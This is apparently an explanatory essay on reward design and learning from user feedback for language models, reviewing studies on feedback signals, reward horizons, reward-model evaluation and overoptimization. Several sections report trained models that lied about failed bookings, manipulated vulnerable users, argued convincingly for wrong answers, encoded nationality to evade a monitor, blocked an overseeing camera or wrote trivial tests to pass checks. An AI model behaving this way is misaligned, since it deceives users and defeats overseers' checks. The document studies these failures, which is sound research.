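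Feedback can be hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every user message in a set of conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. The researchers also treated all feedback as referring to the latest response, although users sometimes want an earlier one revised.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback has been judged a poor signal because the tests of it are flawed. They had two models revise real responses with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better.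 It picked the fixed one 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks, because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with a human annotator (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better (kappa 0.81) on responses in which the researchers had planted an error. On those responses, the complaint raised the rate of fixes from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen, and the judge picked the fixed answer 55% of the time for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. Judges can therefore miss improvements that a user would notice. But this experiment only tested revisions of individual answers, so it doesn't show that training on complaints improves answers to new requests.

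*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that people preferred a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on responses rewritten using users' follow-up messages over the original model 72.6% of the time. The trained model also scored 2 to 6 points higher than one trained on rewrites from scratch on three measures that took the user into account.

### How learning from replies can decay

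Those experiments measured one round of training. A deployed system might learn from replies every night, with each night's errors affecting the next day's work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with a 0.6-billion-parameter shopping agent. Each day the agent attempted 30 purchases, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the agent's score on new tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

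Another version used a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. It scored conversations as successes when users politely gave up. For example, it gave its top score when a user thanked the agent warmly for trying and then left without buying anything. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to scores between 0 and 3, and never recovered.

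Kongsilp then had the reading model decide first whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. On recorded reactions, the model then mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and surrenders for success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons came from failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test an agent that received equally few from a perfect judge.

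Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer comparison, since every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reading model, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. The models were very small, the users were simulated, and the agent mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a larger assistant might not collapse so easily.

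### Why the results differ

Users who volunteer feedback aren't a random sample. Liu and colleagues found that many LMSYS users who gave positive feedback were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A wider range of users seems to help. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of the same size, they got better reward models from the one with ten times as many people.

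Users' silence affects each method differently. FACA's simulator answers every message, so an unhappy customer always replies, while a real one may close the window without replying. Peng and colleagues discard neutral replies, which avoids treating silence as dislike but also removes most users who were satisfied and moved on. Kongsilp's more cautious reading model learned from only 10% to 13% of the agent's successful attempts, because clear approval was rare.

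Users' goals also change. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad, and training on the reply could make the assistant give everyone vegan recipes. A language model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) has a separate category for constraints that the agent could have inferred from the user's profile or the context. Penalizing the agent makes sense for missing those constraints, but not when the user has just thought of a new one.

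A personal assistant should learn one user's tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers. After 200 interactions, the trained model beat the original more than 95% of the time. When they reversed the simulated user's tastes, the model adapted to the new ones. They warn that this adaptability could also let a user gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

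Finally, users can be wrong, often because they can't see the result. Kongsilp also tested an agent that changed bookings and orders in a database customers couldn't see. The customers' thanks were sincere and the reading model understood them correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. After 30 days of learning from the accepted conversations, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent's overall success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered it, to 13%, so learning from failed conversations may account for only part of the fall. FACA's largest gains were in Telecom, where customers could see whether their phones worked, and its reward always included the checked outcome.

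## How far ahead a reward should look

The designer has to choose between rewarding each response as people judge it at the time and rewarding what follows, whether over the rest of the conversation or long after it. A judgment made at the time can be wrong, as when a customer thanks an assistant for booking a flight and learns at the airport that the booking failed. Waiting for the customer's later judgment would correct the reward, but it would also give the assistant a reason to influence that judgment in the meantime.

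The usual control is the discount factor $\gamma$. Training raises the total

$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and at $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally.

Suppose the assistant can present the photo script in two ways. It can say the script is ready for the whole collection, which the user rates 0.8. Or it can ask the user to try the script on a few photos from each camera first, which is more trouble and which the user rates 0.5. Five steps later, the careful answer receives another 0.6 because the photos are in order, and the confident one receives nothing.

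| Discount factor | "Ready to run" | "Test it first" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The careful answer wins once $\gamma$ is above 0.87. If the result took 50 steps to appear, $\gamma$ would have to be above 0.986.

A designer can also stop counting rewards after $N$ steps. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this changes the difference between two policies' totals by at most $\gamma^{N+1}R/(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward at one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, stopping after 10 steps can change the difference by up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 by up to 0.05. But the bound is small partly because discounting already gives later rewards little weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a harm that appears after 50 steps counts for about 0.5% of its size.

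### Ratings given before the result is known

When people rate advice on the spot, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant has just supplied much of what they base the guess on. If $U$ is the benefit the user ends up with, then roughly

$$\text{rating now} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{user's belief}}[U] \qquad \text{rating later} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{what happens}}[U]$$

An assistant can raise the first quantity by making the user too optimistic. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims about the product, so exaggerating them can't improve the simulated result.

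They tested this with a shopping assistant. It could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't and had to ask. The customer's benefit was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for buying a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

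Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO on immediate judgements, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit was −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. Training on judgements made after the simulated outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised benefit to +0.18. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, the benefit was still +0.12, so the method didn't depend on an especially good simulator.

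The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
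| Average benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. This is good evidence that on-the-spot ratings can miss serious harm. It is weaker evidence that simulation works in general, because whether the purchase was good depended on one fact about the product. Participants also had an assigned requirement that the assistant couldn't talk them out of. It would be far harder to simulate whether advice about a quarrel or a career worked out.

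### Wrong answers that convince

An evaluator who is short of time has a similar problem. The answer may already be right or wrong, but checking it takes longer than the evaluator has. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model is trained to increase a reward with this weakness.

One task was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer. The reward came from either a model trained on judgements of such arguments or a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The other task was to write a program, and the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs tend to write a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes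 per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained story model invented more believable quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

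Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since challenged this finding in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that training had cut the prompts to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except the policy's arguments for its answers.

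Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using Llama 3.1, full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the missing text had prevented learning. However, reward didn't rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally, so that pattern must have come partly from the older model or another detail of the setup.

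They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but it is now unclear whether ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can see the relevant text, would have the same effect. Wen and colleagues' own comparison adds to the doubt, since models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when they answered incorrectly. Giving the evaluator better information may therefore matter more than delaying the judgement, at least where the answer can be checked straight away.

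### Changing the user to earn approval

Waiting for a later verdict assumes that it will be better than an earlier one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, because an AI system may change the person who gives the verdict.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob currently scores this at −100, but seeing the material converts him, and he then scores each further item at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him gives a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three, so a system that looks one step ahead leaves him alone, while one that looks three steps ahead converts him. In an endless conversation, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

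Nobody deceives Bob about how satisfied he is, so showing him the outcome doesn't help. Asking him only at the end makes the problem worse, because the converted Bob then scores his own conversion at +100, so converting him raises the reward even over a single step.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, that rule would reward the system for keeping him one, even if he later changed his mind. The rule can also push people into situations they don't want to be in. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his original preferences talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him one.

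They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and find a flaw in each. Some rules reward the system for influence that the user may not want. Others are so cautious that the system often does nothing. One of these permits a policy only if every version of the user would like it at least as much as inaction, and for Bob that leaves only inaction. The scores alone also aren't enough to identify which influence is bad, because someone who hates exercise at first and comes to love it could have the same scores.

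A short horizon isn't always safer. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, because users click right away and lose trust only later. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon discourages harm that users will eventually rate poorly, but it also encourages harm that prevents them from giving poor ratings.

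The argument is about the best policy for a given reward, which training may never find. For a simple case with two sets of preferences and a permanent switch between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that causing the switch earns more reward over a long enough horizon if the user's average score afterwards can be higher than any policy could achieve without it. This condition may not hold where people's tastes are stable or the assistant has little effect on them. It is easier to meet for a companion that someone talks to every day than for a tool that renames files. The difficulty applies to OpenAI's stated turn to long-term satisfaction and to any reward based on retention, since a user may come back because the product helped or because they have grown dependent on it.

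### Simulated users and audiences

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for such behaviour in training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly had simulated users rate conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then trained the model on those ratings with KTO. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to say that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked it, as a therapy chatbot, about urges such as taking drugs, it learned to encourage the users who would reward encouragement.

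The harm appeared even when the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users open to manipulation and had the other 98% reward sound advice. The model learned to use background descriptions to identify the 2%, encouraged them, and behaved properly with everyone else. If a model harms every user in a 2% minority and nobody else, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harm.

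Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began discouraging people from booking, which is harder to spot.

These results are weaker evidence about long horizons than they seem. The therapy conversations lasted one turn and the booking ones two, so the rewards were mostly immediate, and in the booking conversations a passenger left without a ticket would eventually have punished the lie. In the setting closest to Carroll and colleagues' argument, the model nudged undecided users towards a harmful act, because those who went through with it enjoyed it and rated later messages more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried horizons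 of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm over one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. This evidence doesn't settle whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse in language models.

Approval from an audience raises a related problem, because the people who reward a message may not be the ones it harms. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages about the same subject, and the models were trained to imitate the message the majority chose. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged messages from the second version.

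| Problem flagged | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

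El and Zou's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell. Qwen made misleading sales claims in about four more of the 1,024 test pitches, and it hardly became better at selling. Most of the changes are in the harmful direction, but they are small and uneven.

El and Zou checked in one case whether the gain in appeal carried over to people, and it did. Human participants chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Every message was judged immediately, so this experiment doesn't test a longer horizon either. Delaying the judgment would probably help with sales. For example, one trained model's pitch called a smartwatch case silicone although the product description didn't mention the material, and a buyer could check that once the case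 arrived. A delay would help less with a false death toll in a news post, since most readers never learn the true one.

### Training one step at a time with a far-sighted overseer

A designer can separate looking ahead from being rewarded for what happens. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action only on its own reward, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$. But they add an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

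$$\text{reward for action } a = r_{\text{now}}(s,a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s,a)$$

The overseer scores each action without seeing its consequences. The assistant can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. It has no incentive to set up a trick that earns reward three steps later, because that reward is never credited to the earlier action. Ordinary RLHF on single responses already trains one step at a time. This approach differs mainly in asking raters to judge where a response will lead as well as whether they like it.

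In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were correct but not whether they were thorough. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn a reward of 0.9, and the code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones.

| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit to test-writing, ordinary training | Credit to test-writing, one-step training |
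|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests, while one-step training has no preference. In the experiment, where both methods received the same rewards at each step, ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests. It earned a higher measured reward than one-step training, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

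The second test involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for some nationalities, which signaled nationality without triggering the monitor. With one-step training, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

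The third was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. Agents trained over a longer horizon blocked the camera and pushed in a second box, but the one-step agent didn't.

The drawback is that the policy can't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. In the grid game, adding noise to the overseer's estimates made the one-step agent less reliable, and when the estimates were very noisy, an agent needed a longer horizon to play well. A compromise is to count real rewards for a few steps and use the overseer's estimate for everything after that, although each extra step gives the agent more opportunity to cheat. All three environments were designed so that cheating would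 earn more reward, so the results show that the method can prevent cheating but not how much it would reduce performance in an ordinary product. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for models whose plans people can't follow and don't recommend it for the systems of their time.

One-step training also does not prevent single-step tricks. An answer that flatters the overseer, or wrongly convinces them that it will help, still earns approval. Liang and colleagues tried to fix these failures by showing evaluators the outcome, but Farquhar and colleagues reply that this brings back multi-step tricks. They tested a version of the idea on the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result of that decision as the approval. The model soon learned again to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, because that swayed the frozen copy.

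The two results are compatible. In the shop, the later check relied on a fact about a product, which the assistant's writing could not change. In the loan task, the outcome depended on a decision-maker that the summary could influence. A later reward is safest when it depends on a result that the assistant can improve only by doing the job, such as whether every photo has the right date in its name. If the reward depends on how the user feels later, an overseer's forecast may be a better guide, as long as the overseer can tell good advice from advice that only sounds good.

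## Testing a reward before and during training

Once the designer has chosen the feedback, the weights and the horizon, they still don't know whether training on the reward will improve the assistant. The easiest tests need only the reward model and some labelled responses. Later tests need a trained policy, and the last ones need real users.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Designers usually start by measuring the reward model's accuracy. They keep some preference pairs out of its training and count how often it scores the preferred response higher.

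Noisy labels can hide progress on this test. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses from Meta's AI characters. Their reward model matched one annotator's choice 59.0% of the time both before and after training on this data. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Using only unanimous pairs reduces the noise but leaves out the cases where people really differ.

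A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on the age of the test pairs. A reward model trained on Meta's data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of held-out pairs from the September batch, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. When annotators chatted with the characters live, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. A random sample of old pairs would not have shown this decline, so holding out the newest batch is safer.

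An average score can also hide a weak subject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six subjects, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between right answers such as "red" and "green". The table shows three of the highest-scoring models in 2025.

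| Subject | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Facts | 84.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| Relevance | 98.4 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| **Average** | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 |

QRM-Gemma-2 is excellent on safety but not much better than guessing on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Its average score is therefore a poor reason to choose it for an assistant that must follow formats.

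The same kind of breakdown exposes a reward model's preference for longer responses. Suppose people chose the longer response in 70% of the test pairs, and the model agrees with them on 90% of those pairs but only 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 75%, even though it picks the wrong response in most of the pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

The most relevant test uses the policy's own outputs, because the reward model will score those in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model entirely on responses from a public dataset. It ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. In their experiments, reward models with this pattern produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking. To run the test, a team samples pairs of responses from the current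 policy, asks people to choose the better response in each pair, and compares their choices with the reward model's scores.

### Why accuracy doesn't predict training results

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it picks responses. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

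In PPO training, reward models with higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce better policies. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The researchers therefore advise using a top reward model's recipe to train one from one's own base model, rather than downloading the finished reward model.

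Other benchmarks have the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the original RewardBench score and results after RLHF among the best reward models at the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results for its own benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, so even 0.37 could be due to chance.

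One reason for the gap is that accuracy ignores the distance between scores, which matters in training but not in picking the best response. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

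Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply this variance by 100, so they first put all reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if its scores differ mainly between responses the policy almost never generates.

Suppose the policy gives answers A, B, C and D equally often, and people rank them in that order from best to worst. Two reward models each wrongly rank C above B but order the other five pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. Both score a perfect answer at 1 and gibberish at −1, but the policy writes neither. Each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\text{score} - \text{average score}}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

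| Answer | Wide scores | Probability after one round | Narrow scores | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 41% | 0.26 | 27% |
| B | 0.20 | 22% | 0.20 | 25% |
| C | 0.40 | 27% | 0.22 | 25% |
| D | −0.60 | 10% | 0.12 | 23% |

Training on the narrow scores takes ten rounds to achieve what training on the wide scores achieves in one. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, extra rounds never close the gap, because the optimal policy makes A only about four times as likely as D under the narrow scores, but more than a million times as likely under the wide ones.

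GRPO would compute identical advantages from both reward models' scores, which would hide the difference between them. But the narrow scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and a scoring error of that size could easily reverse the order of two answers.

Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance shrinks, the training time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several rewards, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained some of the weaker reward models on the policy's own responses and others on the public dataset. They also built a reward that ranked responses in the true order but gave them scores that were closer together.

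| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half from the policy, half from the dataset | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. Across the seven rewards, the gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate reward that they had deliberately designed to raise quality slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with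 the gain, at 0.94.

A reward model whose scores are widely spread but inaccurate can mislead training. In another experiment, the least accurate of four public reward models had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gain in its own score, but not in true quality. A reward model's spread can also be wide on one policy's responses and narrow on another's, which may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from mismatched base models.

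Measuring the spread takes only a few sampled responses per prompt. Nie and colleagues also use the spread to choose training prompts. When they instead chose prompts with low average scores, role-play and romantic chats appeared four times too often, because the reward model gave long conversations lower scores regardless of their quality.

### How true quality rises and then falls

A reward model that passes all these tests is still an approximation, and training tends to find responses that it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against a small reward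 model and tracked how the large one scored the resulting responses.

They tried two ways of optimising. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and the other method was PPO. They measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 16 gives 1.8 and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. The large model's score followed

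$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it erodes. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient, and each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The table uses invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and 0.6 and 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

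| Distance $d$ | Responses needed for best-of-n | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | Impractical | – | 1.48 |
| 12 | Impractical | – | 1.24 |

In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning had to move further from the starting model than best-of-n did to achieve the same gain, but its true score peaked higher. The small model's score kept rising after the true score had turned down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to 60,000.

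Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If true quality has a variance of 3 among responses and independent, normally distributed errors have a variance of 1, then three quarters of any rise in the score is real, so true quality still rises, though by less than the score. If true quality falls, errors must be larger or more lopsided among the highest-scoring responses. One reason, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that reward models learn from the starting model's outputs, which include few examples of responses that deserve a very high score.

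Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much new data helped a lot, but training on the same data four times didn't help.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If responses have normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence is at most $K$, and the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, they prove that the gain can't exceed

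$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a relevant answer to the prompt. Moving further from the starting model stops helping once $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify an increase in $K$ of only about 2.3.

They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The experiment selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

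Overoptimization also affects methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, and that correcting for response length doesn't eliminate the decline in quality.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models as judges that pick the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the reference ratings. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than direct judges did on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the direct judges produced policies with a higher peak rating. A reasoning judge can also become a worse reward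 as it becomes more accurate. Policies did better with one that was 79.2% accurate than with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

The reference judge also answered directly and came from the same model family as the judges that did well, so it may share their preferences. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the policies trained with direct judges in only 42. The policies had also become repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories had the same opening line, which suggests that training had begun to exploit the reference judge's preferences too.

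### Meta's version 12

The clearest case in a released product is version 12 of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Version 11 had raised engagement depth (how much active users chat) by 18.2% and engagement breadth (how regularly people use the characters) by 4.47%. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculate how often a reward model scores the new version's responses higher than the old one's. For successful versions, this rate was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors testing the characters.

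In the live trial, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and had overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model. Their account is inconsistent about whether the two win rates came from one reward model or from two trained on different traffic. Either way, the win rates disagreed, and the lower one was the better warning of the live results.

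Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. This alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 did very well despite the increase. The team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emoji use.

Meta then adopted a rule to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, with a target of 60%, and to treat a large gap between internal and user traffic as a warning. It followed the rule for versions 13 to 15, and engagement rose again.

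The numbers probably don't transfer to other products. They come from a handful of releases with one clear failure, and other changes between versions may have contributed to that failure. A win rate also ignores the size of each win. A policy that adds one favoured phrase to every answer could win 90% of comparisons with almost no change in quality, while one that greatly improves a quarter of its answers and ties on the rest would score only 62.5%, counting each tie as half a win. The limit also applies to each release separately. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if three successive versions each beat the previous one 60% of the time, the third would beat the original 77% of the time. Meta collects new labels and retrains its reward model between versions, but a team that keeps the same reward model should limit the total change instead. More generally, teams can compare scores from different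 sources and investigate any unusually large win.

### What the remedies achieve

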